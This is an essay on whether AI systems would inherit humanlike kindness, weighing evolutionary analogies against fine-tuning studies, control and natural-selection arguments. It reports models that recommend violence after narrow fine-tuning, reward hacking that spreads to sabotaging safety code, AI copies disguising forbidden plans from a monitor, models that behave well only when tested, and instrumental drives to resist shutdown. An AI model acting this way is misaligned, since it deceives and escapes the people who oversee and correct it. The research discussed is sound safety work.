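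Byrnes agrees that people think about others by analogy with themselves, but he denies that this alone makes them care. Someone who comes from behind to win a game at the last minute may vividly picture the opponent's dismay and chuckle, and a torturer benefits from knowing what hurts. A commenter on his post suggests that empathy could survive in a very social species whose young depend on others, because the happiness of those around them really does predict their own. Byrnes replies that children drop most childhood rules once the reasons for them no longer apply. For example, he was not allowed to drive as a boy, but he didn't grow up feeling that driving was wrong.

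This reply also weakens the wincing explanation. If learning corrects the spillover within minutes, using a humanlike brain as a template can't explain lasting sympathy, and some other mechanism must have evolved to maintain it. Byrnes thinks such mechanisms exist. If they do, human kindness depends on another special mechanism, which supports Soares. But although nobody can recreate the history of the primates, researchers could identify a specific mechanism and perhaps build it on purpose.

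### Cooperation without affection

The more common argument that kindness would recur, which Soares summarises in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, relies on an AI's circumstances rather than on brains. A real AI has limited computing power, so it has to pursue subgoals, and some of these may resemble ours. It also lives among other intelligent creatures, who treat it better if they can understand and trust it. These pressures are similar to the ones that made humans fair and honest.

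Competition can strengthen kindness. A group whose members help one another will usually beat the same number of loners, and cooperation has evolved separately in wolves, ants and many other animals. Cooperating groups then need ways to deal with cheats. People can't work out the full consequences of every theft, so they follow a general rule against stealing, teach it to their children and come to value it for its own sake. If many AIs with similar power had to deal with one another repeatedly, they might arrive at comparable rules.

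The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya calls this kind of outcome natural alignment. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) points out that sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies without being closely related, because both had to move fast through water. Moral rules might converge in the same way. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out.

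The example also shows that such convergence may be limited. A rule against killing members of one's own group protects humans only if the AI counts them as members. Sekatskaya limits the argument to societies in which cooperation still benefits everyone. The conditions that led humans to develop their rules may not hold for AI either. Machines that can inspect one another's code need trust less, and those that can calculate the results of each theft have less need for a rule against stealing. Such machines might cooperate perfectly without valuing anything a person would call friendship.

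Sekatskaya answers this with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill". Anyone who takes it stops caring about babies and may start to enjoy killing them. Most people would refuse the pill even for a large reward and with no risk of punishment, and learning that their tenderness is a product of evolution would not change their minds. An AI able to rewrite itself might refuse to delete its concern for humans for the same reason. She thinks this would require the AI to identify with its values and to have rights of its own, since a mind that experiences moral rules as threats has a motive to remove them. The thought experiment is a good reply to the view that a clever AI would automatically discard its kindness. But it starts with people who already love babies, so it doesn't explain how an AI would become kind, and it is weaker for an AI that is only partly kind.

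Living things have to keep feeding and repairing themselves or die. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that they evolved internal checks that stop them from making fatal mistakes. For example, an animal may spit out a bitter berry before it is poisoned. These checks were the first values, and they were selfish at first because organisms competed for the same food. AI systems don't maintain themselves, and people select them for usefulness, so Heylighen sees no reason for them to want power over anyone. An AI would lack the affection that humans inherited, but it would also lack their inherited greed and rivalry.

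That removes one source of danger, but an AI could still do harm without hostility, as a builder who drains a marsh harms frogs he has nothing against. Heylighen replies that nobody could build a powerful mind with arbitrary goals, because a mind needs values to know what deserves its attention. In chess, with about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns, there are some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, too many for any machine to examine. A player therefore needs some sense of which moves matter, but chess programs have acquired one without any concern for their opponents. Heylighen's argument is stronger for language models, whose sense of what matters comes from human writing.

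### Byrnes's ruthless learner

Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable AI would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it, and would not care who lived or died. He wrote *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

An AI that could found a company and run it well for years must have some way of finding the right actions. Byrnes sees two ways that work in practice. The first is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does that. The second is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that will bring them about. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work in this second way, and he believes the human brain does too.

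Such algorithms turn mild goals into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a search for whatever makes happiness most certain, which might mean drugging the human by force. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes cites the experience of people who built these systems before language models became dominant. In one well-known experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on another block, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and the robot turned the block upside down instead.

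Humans are consequentialists on this account, and most are not ruthless. Byrnes regards them as an exception that needs explaining, and he credits the social instincts that evolution added. Programmers could try to add something similar, but he argues that nobody yet knows how. He agrees that today's language models are not ruthless either, because they get most of their abilities by imitating people who aren't. He expects this to end, either because imitation will never take AI far beyond what humans already know and developers will turn to consequentialist systems that can go further, or because someone will extend language models' abilities by making them consequentialist.

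The best objection in the comments is that the second path starts from a human base. A language model that later learned to pursue outcomes might pursue humanlike ones, with something like human social instincts already in place. The same commenter notes that developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more than they did, which makes it less clear that abilities come mainly from imitation. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a virtual world, with no new human data. To develop new sciences, they would have to keep deciding which ideas to retain, and he thinks only results could guide those decisions for so long. He expects that what they had learned from humans would be diluted over the centuries. He also doubts that current models could develop new sciences this way. In his view, they can imitate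 someone before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not how that person learned it.

The commenter responds that people in such a box would also go by results, but that their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. Human history fits this, since, as Byrnes himself points out, people have built all their science and technology since the Stone Age with no data from outside, and they still care about one another. But each generation inherits those instincts through its genes, however much its science has changed, while a language model's kindness is in the same adjustable settings as everything else it learns. Experiments are needed to find out whether long training on results would wear that kindness away. They are also needed to test Byrnes's low opinion of what language models can discover, which he published in February 2026 and which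 new models could overturn. If they did, his conclusion would rest on the claim that such models must have become ruthless along the way, which is the less well supported half of his argument.

His claim is also narrower than the title suggests. An algorithm that searches hard for the best way to reach a goal will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. If the goal included people's welfare, described without loopholes, the same search would serve them well. Byrnes says he would in principle be happy with a ruthless consequentialist as emperor of the universe if it were creating a wonderful future, though he considers trying this extremely dangerous.

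### One part in a billion

An AI might not have to be very kind for humans to survive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in 2023 in response to Soares's argument about cosmopolitan values. Soares would welcome a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in strange ways, but he regards the wish to let others flourish as a human value, which an AI will not have automatically. Christiano didn't dispute that. He objected to the further idea that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms.

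Christiano argued that people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. If an AI cared that much about humans, or even a trillionth as much as it cared about its main goals, it might leave them alone, because doing so would take so little of its resources. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI used all the rest and was willing to give up a millionth of that amount for humans, it could give up about two thousand times the light the Earth receives.

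Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, and thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody. But he objected to estimates near 100 percent. He said Yudkowsky's list of accidents is a reason not to rely too heavily on the human case, but only someone who already assumes that kindness is very strange would take it as a reason to expect almost none. In Soares's paraphrase, the one intelligent species we know has this slight kindness, so perhaps we start with a 50 percent chance that the next will too. The peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10 percent, but hardly to 0.1 percent.

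A single case is weak evidence about whether kindness would arise again. It is still better evidence than our approval of our own world, because a species that cared nothing for outsiders would also approve of itself but would not have nature reserves.

Soares doubted that humans have quite the kindness Christiano described. He might spend five dollars to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping them develop until they understood friendship, which no fish wants. An AI that "helped" humans in that spirit might turn them into something they would dread becoming. Christiano answered that when ordinary people want to help somebody and learn that the person hates their plan, they try another. Noticing that humans don't want to die takes no deep theory of what they really want. Another participant added that a helper afraid of doing damage could always leave the other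 party alone.

This seems right about deliberate help, but slight concern can fail in other ways. An AI with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of human spite. Christiano granted that and said he was arguing only against indifference. Timing also matters. An AI that has the whole Sun would give up very little by leaving the Earth its sunlight. But at the start, when the Earth is all it has, sparing humans could mean giving up a large share of everything it wants, and a preference with a billionth of the weight would be too weak to justify that.

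### Animals

Trade and kindness often look the same from outside. A shopkeeper who is polite to a rich customer may be fond of him or may only want his money, and nobody can tell which unless the customer goes broke. Most of the argument from cooperation concerns partners who have something to offer. Humans would have less and less to offer an AI that could do everything they do at lower cost. When tractors and cars replaced horses, people bred far fewer of them, and the horses that remain are kept largely because someone likes them.

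The treatment of animals is the best test of what humans do for creatures that can't bargain, and the results are mixed. People pay for animal shelters and set aside land for wildlife, and they would probably be willing to spend more than a millionth of what they have on protecting the weak. But they spend far more on meat, eggs and cheese, most of it from animals kept in conditions those animals would avoid if they could. This is compatible with Christiano's premise, since people can care a little about chickens but more about what they eat. How well a weak creature fares depends on how much the strong care about it compared with how much they would gain by not caring, and wild animals do fairly well on land that nobody wants.

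People can also care about animals without caring whether they continue to exist. One person who replied to Christiano hates factory farming and would give a large part of his money to end it. He likes chickens and wishes them well, but he would be untroubled by a future without them. An AI with the same attitude to people might make sure that no human suffered but see no reason for more humans to exist.

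Unlike chickens, humans can explain what they want. Christiano had in mind a weaker species that could communicate clearly, and people may well treat talking creatures better than silent ones. But slaveholders understood what enslaved people said. It took rebellions, escapes and allies with votes before most slaveholders gave way, and humans facing a much more powerful AI might have none of these.

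## How AI training differs from natural selection

Whether an AI would be kind, or have any other value, depends partly on how people make it, and that process differs from natural selection. Selection changes genomes, which build brains that then learn for themselves, while gradient descent changes the network directly. A genome also stores much less information than a large network. AI systems learn from human text and human feedback, and their developers can inspect them, test them and train them again. These differences all weaken the comparison with evolution, but they don't all support the same answer.

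### Genomes and networks

Suppose a boy of ten starts to enjoy cruelty. Natural selection can't act on this until he is old enough to have children, and then only if his cruelty affects how many he has. Even then, it changes how common his genes are in the next generation, not the boy himself. The brains of that generation still have to learn from their own experience, guided by the reward circuits that their genes build. By contrast, if a chatbot gives a cruel answer during training, gradient descent can take just seconds to adjust the settings that produced it.

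Developers can therefore shape values more precisely than natural selection could, and the mismatch between genetic fitness and human desires is weak evidence that AI's values will differ as much from what developers intend. But direct adjustment wouldn't help in the maze where every door is red, because a system that wants red things makes no mistakes there for training to correct.

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome would fit in about 750 megabytes. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, one of the language models that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested for misbehaviour in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, has 70 billion settings. At the common precision of 16 bits each, they take up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much as the genome. Even the smallest model they tested, with four billion settings, takes up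 more than ten times as much as the genome. Storage size is only a rough guide to useful information, because much of the genome may do nothing for the body and a network often works nearly as well with its settings rounded off.

A genome can make a baby like sweetness because the baby is born with taste buds that the liking can attach to. It would have much more trouble making anyone like copies of their genes, because the child would first have to learn what genes are, and the genome would have to pick out that idea before the brain's connections exist. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that evolution has to specify a brain through the narrow channel of DNA, and that machine learning seems different in this respect. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the genome's task to choosing an AI's goals by setting only the network's layout and a few training options before it learns, which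 nobody is trying to do. If no genome of reasonable size could make people want copies of their genes, the fact that ours doesn't is very weak evidence about whether developers can give a network a goal.

However, the network's extra room also leaves space for habits and preferences that nobody chose, and makes them harder to find. A genome has to build drives from things a young animal can sense, such as pain, warmth and the taste of food, which may be one reason people everywhere share those drives. No comparable constraint forces two large networks with the same score to resemble each other.

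### Human text and human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a vast amount of human writing. To predict how a letter of condolence continues, it has to learn something about grief and tact. It therefore has some concept of kindness before anyone rewards it for being kind, whereas early humans had no concept of fitness while selection was shaping them. Trainers can strengthen a concept that is already there, which is the best reason to expect an AI's values to be fairly close to human ones. This reason doesn't depend on evolution, and it is a better argument for hope than the fact that a blind process gave a good result before.

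Human writing also describes swindlers and murderers, and a model that predicts a swindler's next line has learned something about swindling. A model can learn what kindness is without becoming kind. People who give feedback during training can correct a model in ways that natural selection never could, but they can also be fooled. A chatbot can raise its score by persuading a user that it helped, whereas a squirrel has to actually survive the winter to reproduce in the spring. Rewards from human judges therefore encourage deception in a way that survival and reproduction did not, at least where the judges can't check the work.

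### Inspection and testing

AI developers can examine a model before releasing it, whereas natural selection has no step for examining an animal's mind before it goes out into the world. Developers can stop a training run, hold thousands of trial conversations with the model, look for signs of deception inside the network, and try a new method on a small model before using it on a large one. An engineer in charge of human evolution could have noticed the first person who preferred sweetness to nutrition and changed the reward.

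The value of testing depends on what the tests miss. Suppose developers train 1,000 candidate models, of which 490 are sound, 500 have faults that show up in tests, and 10 have faults that don't. Testing removes the 500, so the share of faulty models falls from 51 percent to 2 percent. But every remaining faulty model has a fault the tests can't detect, and the share of such models has doubled from 1 percent to 2 percent. Testing has nearly solved the problem if the hidden faults are minor, but the developers may be more confident than they should be if a remaining model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

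### Pope's case against the analogy

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses differences like these to argue against drawing lessons about AI from evolution in general. The "sharp left turn" is a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable across many fields at once while the methods that kept them aligned stop working. Its supporters point out that human abilities grew very quickly on an evolutionary timescale. Pope denies that this growth, or the mismatch between fitness and human values, is evidence about AI.

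Pope argues that ancestral and modern humans are, in AI terms, two separate training runs of the same learning system on different data. The usual account treats them as one system that selection trained in the ancestral environment and that later encountered condoms and diet drinks. But people alive today did all their learning in modern surroundings, and a brain learns in far more steps than selection does. By Pope's estimate, a brain that changes itself twice a second does so about 1.2 billion times in twenty years, while selection takes one step per generation. Comparing ancestral and modern humans therefore doesn't show what happens when people train a single system in one environment and then use it in another.

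Pope thinks AI training would repeat evolution's result for the same reasons only if a developer built an inner learner whose own reward did not include human values, gave it billions of times more optimization than the outer process had, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from the explosions, because they happen when the "insane space clowns" who run the company use landmines as hubcaps.

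Bayes's rule helps to locate the disagreement. Let G be the claim that trained minds generally end up wanting something other than what training rewarded, and let M be the mismatch in humans. Then

P(G | M) / P(not G | M) = [P(M | G) / P(M | not G)] × [P(G) / P(not G)]

Suppose we start with 50 percent confidence in G, and M is certain if G is true. If M had only a 25 percent chance of happening without any general tendency, seeing it raises our confidence in G to 80 percent. If M had a 95 percent chance anyway, because of how evolution works, our confidence rises only to 51 percent. Pope thinks M would have happened anyway.

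The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied after the essay won first prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he imagines a history in which civilization grew slowly over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argues that anyone who learned this had happened would surely become less worried about AI, so learning that it didn't happen should make us more worried. The reasoning is sound, but how much more worried we should be depends on how likely that history was. If early humans couldn't want genetic fitness without having a concept of it, that history was always unlikely, and learning that it didn't happen should hardly change how worried we are.

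Mowshowitz also finds Pope's conditions much too strict. He argues that an inner learner would be just as dangerous if nobody had built it deliberately. It wouldn't need to be billions of times more powerful than the outer process, only better at whatever mattered and too strong for the outer process to restrain. He points out that natural selection does supervise human culture to some extent. Religious orders that forbade their members to have children stayed small, for example. That restraint worked better when cultures changed slowly, and many people now belong to cultures that have very low birth rates.

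Mowshowitz doesn't find the point about separate training runs comforting either. He argues that if the same learning system develops such different values when its surroundings change, values depend heavily on the details of training. Developers keep changing those details, with new data and new methods for each more capable system. The warning is fair, although developers at least choose the data, while no one chose the surroundings in which modern humans grow up.

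Pope's description also fits learned values better than inborn ones. Newborn babies like sugar before they have learned much, so separate training runs can't explain why the taste for sweetness now misleads people. Even if Pope is right about learned values, a fixed reward, such as a chatbot's thumbs-up ratings, can lose its link to what it used to accompany.

### What culture did

Pope's history depends on the claim that before humans had culture, whatever an animal had learned was lost when it died, and only genes passed to the next generation. In his account, human abilities grew rapidly once culture let people pass on what they had learned. He thinks modern AI developers have no such obstacle to remove, so he doesn't expect a comparable leap in AI.

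One objection is that animals never faced such an obstacle to passing on learning. Many young animals imitate their parents. Mothers pass on useful microbes and chemical signals, and beavers leave dams to their young. Monkeys also have a lot of neural machinery for copying others. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of their brains are "mirror" neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If animals could already pass on learning and still left most of the benefit unused, something else must help explain why humans changed so fast.

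Alternatively, culture may have been a new kind of evolution. Customs and ideas spread from person to person, and the ones that spread best became common whether or not they helped people pass on their genes. A vow of chastity, for example, can win converts for centuries even though those who keep it have no children. On this account, some human values came from a second process that started by accident and that genes never controlled. Nobody knows exactly what started it, so nobody can rule out that AI systems learning from one another would start something similar.

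Defenders of Pope can answer that a dam or a hormone carries far less information than speech, and that imitation teaches what to do but not why. A child who hears that the red berries made her uncle ill knows more than one who has only seen her mother avoid them. The objection makes Pope's account of the past less certain, but the analogy is still a poor basis for predicting what AI will do, because it relies on an event that nobody understands.

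### Learning within one life

Pope thinks AI training is better compared to how individual people learn their values during their lives than to natural selection. Learning adjusts the same connections that a brain thinks with, as gradient descent does in a neural network, and both brains and networks have enormous numbers of connections. Billions of people have learned this way, and researchers can watch children do it, whereas humans evolved only once and researchers have to guess at much of what selection favoured.

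This comparison leads to a milder forecast. People come to love the people and things that go along with pleasure, so they don't single-mindedly seek whatever their brains reward. Most people, for example, would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family. Their values still don't match what their brains reward, but this mismatch is much less alarming. By analogy, an AI that earned its rewards by helping people might come to care about helping people. It might equally come to care about something else that went along with the rewards, such as being praised.

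All the people in the comparison have human reward circuits. A snake as clever as a person, raised by a loving family and sent to school with other children, might learn chemistry well and still not care about its classmates. Pope accepts that the snake would probably learn very different values. An AI also lacks human reward circuits, but unlike the snake, it learns from records of what humans have thought and felt. In a footnote, Pope denies that a human lifetime is especially informative about AI, and says only that being more informative than evolution is a "stupidly low bar".

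### Looking at the systems themselves

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* would set aside both comparisons, because researchers can now train an AI system, put it in unfamiliar situations and see what it does. Broad analogies may have been a sensible way to think about AI in 2005, before anything like a modern language model existed. Similarly, someone asked about the next war might reasonably guess that it will have fewer than a million casualties, because most wars do. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war in Ukraine that way, because even poor reports from the war itself are far better evidence.

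The post accepts that the human case shows a mismatch can happen. A commenter adds that the point doesn't depend on evolution, since people can't infer a network's goals from its high score without studying it further. Researchers have now done some of that study, and the results don't fully support either side.

### From bad code to bad behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The roughly 6,000 examples showed programming requests answered with code that had security holes, without any warning to the user. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included suggestions to use violence to make quick cash, advice that users electrocute themselves, and arguments for wiping out humanity. On a selected set of questions, about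 a fifth of its answers were misaligned in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

The training examples contained nothing about violence or the fate of humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) summarizes the experiment and describes two comparison sets that did not have the same effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that users had requested for a purpose such as teaching a class. So what spread was apparently something the examples implied about whoever would slip insecure code to an unsuspecting person, rather than a skill at writing bad code.

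In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a related study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. The researchers let a model learn to cheat this way on programming tasks taken from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. The model then misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. As with the teaching examples, the meaning of the act affected what the model learned from it. This study is closer to ordinary AI development than Betley's, because developers do reward models for writing programs that pass tests, but don't usually train them on sabotaged code.

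Domingues and colleagues tried to find out how general the effect is. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen sets of bad examples, making 104 combinations, and tested each on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, from flattery to abuse. They left out test items from the same field as the training examples, so that a model with training in bad medical advice got no extra marks for giving more of it. For twelve of the thirteen sets they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers, and these models hardly changed. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

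shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 60 percent of test cases before fine-tuning and 80 percent afterwards, its shift would be 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The results varied greatly between models.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
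| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Larger models were not consistently safer or more dangerous. The two newest models changed least, which might be good news, but the fine-tuning method altered only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, so the training may have barely changed the relevant settings. Ministral also became less capable in general, and some of its apparent misconduct may be incompetence. After training on insecure code, which started this line of research, the average misalignment rate across the eight models rounded to zero on Betley's eight original questions, although discrimination increased. Other AI models judged nearly all the answers, and each combination had only one training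 run, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

A model trained on examples of bad behaviour in one narrow subject can learn to be bad in general. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a network can learn the narrow version, but that the general version fits the training examples better and more easily survives small disturbances to the network. To get the narrow version, they had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Natural selection similarly kept whichever working proxy was easiest to reach, but in this case researchers could change which solution was easiest.

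Bad behaviour also tends to spread more to questions that the original model represents as close to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for each test question before any fine-tuning. Its rank correlation with bad behaviour after fine-tuning averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. This partly supports Pope, who had expected that training a model to act in a certain way would mainly encourage similar actions in similar circumstances. But what matters is similarity as the network represents it, and few people would have guessed that careless code was near advice to commit crimes by that measure.

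Pope had also argued that no given part of a model's training data was very likely to ruin its alignment, because otherwise current methods wouldn't work on models that learn from so much of the internet. The fine-tuning experiments don't refute this, since the models were given bad examples in concentrated form, after the rest of their training. But they show that a few thousand examples can be enough to ruin a model's alignment, and that the people who choose them may not recognise the danger.

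These experiments support pessimists' claim that training produces values nobody intended, but they give much less support to the claim that such values will be alien. A model that recommends crime and getting rid of humans resembles a villain in a human story more than a paperclip maximizer. If networks learn a broad idea of bad conduct from human writing, they may learn an equally broad idea of good conduct, and the effects of training on a few good examples might spread just as widely. Li and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since they found no general direction of misalignment inside the network that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another.

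AI agents also went beyond what their operators had authorised in several real incidents during 2026, so misconduct isn't limited to models that researchers deliberately trained on bad examples.

### Repairing known faults

In an early experiment in repair, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026, *An Emergent Mirage*) fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round of risky advice made the model misbehave broadly, and about 40 safe examples stopped the misbehavior. The model then stayed well behaved when it was trained on risky advice again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers made the lengths similar, they could corrupt the repaired model again.

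Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a far larger test, in which AI systems did the repairs. Two of the three have positions at Anthropic, whose models they used. They chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking, and assigned each to five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 working in parallel. Each copy read the research literature, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result. The copies could read one another's findings, and they kept proposing methods for up to 48 hours.

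Each fault had three to five tests. The score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so raising a model's honesty from 60 percent to 80 percent scored 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that scored zero on any test got zero overall. The aim was to stop the copies from improving one score and neglecting the rest. Methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

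For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test that the copies had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the faults in almost every case when another AI tried to provoke those faults in open-ended conversations. But methods that the copies had developed against only one test did not carry over well.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing ideas. The AI systems beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which there was one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the AI, because the researchers never saw results and couldn't revise their ideas, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and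 with only 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit of the same ten faults. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

Natural selection has no way to target a list of ten faults, or to make a person less deceitful in half an hour and then test whether she can still do arithmetic. The experiment is good evidence that unintended values need not be permanent when people know what is wrong and can measure it. It also produced a small example of the problem it was meant to solve, as the monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, a copy resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in a few it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a winning method, though Chen and colleagues say their systems weren't trying very hard to avoid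 detection.

### Systems beyond the tests

If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, we can be about 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 3 out of 1,000 similar cases, because a model that failed 3 times in 1,000 would pass every test only about 5 percent of the time. The tests don't limit how often the model might fail under different conditions, such as when it can tell tests from real use or has opportunities that no test offered.

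Something like this already happens with weaker systems. In their survey of earlier work, Domingues and colleagues mention treatments for emergent misalignment that hide it instead of removing it. The treated model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular cue appears. Researchers found the cue in that case, but a system that understood its situation better than they did might respond to cues they would never think of.

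Pope urged researchers to measure whether each advance in AI's abilities makes existing alignment methods less effective, and said they could start immediately. Mowshowitz thinks that relying on such experiments assumes the conclusion, because he and others fear that the methods will fail at levels of ability nobody has yet reached. He grants that the good results so far are some evidence, because they could have been bad. Those results are more reassuring if trouble would build up gradually, with problems in each generation of models giving some warning of those in the next, than if it would appear only once a system could get away with causing it.

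Chen and colleagues' systems could work only on faults that somebody had already found and turned into a test, and the researchers did not check whether the repairs would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. A fault that appears only after days of independent work would take far longer to study than one that shows up in a single answer. Chen and colleagues worry that repairing AI will progress more slowly than making it more capable, because feedback about abilities is often easier to get.

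Pessimists return to evolution partly because it includes a large jump in capability, which these experiments lack. People with much the same genes went from stone tools to contraceptives and rockets, and satisfied old desires in ways that nothing in their past had prepared them for. But this took thousands of years and billions of newly formed brains, and no one was checking what people had come to want. We can use their history to decide what to look for in a far more capable AI, such as a way of getting its rewards that was never available in tests, but not to estimate how likely the AI is to find one or to want it.

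## Competition and breeding among AI systems

Some people find it reassuring that machines have never been through natural selection, which they argue is where the desire for power comes from. Stags fight because stags that fought left more young. A chess program has no such ancestors, so it can beat every human player without wanting power over them. According to *The Selfish Machine*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in 2019.

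The usual reply is that power is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It probably has a reason to acquire money and computers too. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same means. Steve Omohundro concluded in 2008 that unless people build them otherwise, "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation".

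A drive of this kind is narrower than an animal's. An animal fears death whatever it is doing, while a robot that has to deliver a parcel by five o'clock has no reason to resist being switched off at six. The argument also applies only to systems that plan far enough ahead to see that power would help, and Grace thinks buyers would mostly want something more modest. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a May 2026 essay for the magazine Quillette, Boudry says that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. He finds it strange that most writers on AI risk rely on it and neglect natural selection, which has certainly produced selfish and aggressive creatures and could work on computers too.

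### Whether AI meets Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance and differential reproduction, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others. Natural selection occurs if and only if all three hold.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI meets all three conditions for natural selection. Variation is easy to find because an army, a bank and a student want different things from AI and adapt general models to their own purposes. There would be much less of it if a single trustworthy company supplied everyone, a scenario Hendrycks describes but considers highly improbable.

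Inheritance doesn't require exact copying. Developers adjust existing models, reuse designs and training data, and imitate their rivals, so new systems resemble older ones even when a company trains them from scratch. But AI inheritance is much less orderly than that of animals, which get their genes from two parents. A developer can borrow from any number of rivals or replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection explains less as lines of descent mix like this. They also ask where the variation comes from. In animal and plant cells, selection works on rare copying errors, at most about one per ten billion letters of DNA. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most differences between AI systems presumably come from deliberate changes.

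Web browsers illustrate differential reproduction. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated the web, but it became slow and insecure, and users left for rivals such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which now uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Microsoft helps spread Google's design. People likewise use and imitate some AI systems far more than others.

Hendrycks notes that car designs and musical genres also meet the conditions, so meeting them shows only that some traits will spread, not which ones.

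### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread, because natural selection usually favours them and competition will leave developers too little freedom to choose anything else. Suppose two firms use the same AI. One firm tells it never to break the law, and the other tells it not to get caught. The second firm's AI may rarely break the law, but it does better whenever breaking the law would be profitable and nobody would notice. That firm grows, and its competitors copy its instructions or lose business to it. Systems that are hard to turn off could become common in a similar way, without anyone wanting them, because a company is likelier to get rid of a system that is easy to turn off than one that has become part of everything it does.

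Supervision could weaken too. A company might check its AI's work carefully for a year, find nothing wrong and stop checking to save money. A rival that kept checking would have higher costs. Later, AI systems might design their own successors, and Hendrycks thinks many generations could then pass within minutes. Selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, so it could change AI very quickly.

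He calls any behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. One of his examples is the male lion that kills another male's cubs. Their mother is then ready to mate sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread, although lions know nothing about genes. On this definition, an AI that puts a clerk out of work is also selfish, and so is a mechanical loom that replaces workers. So even a good argument that AI will be selfish in this sense doesn't show that it will deceive people or resist their control.

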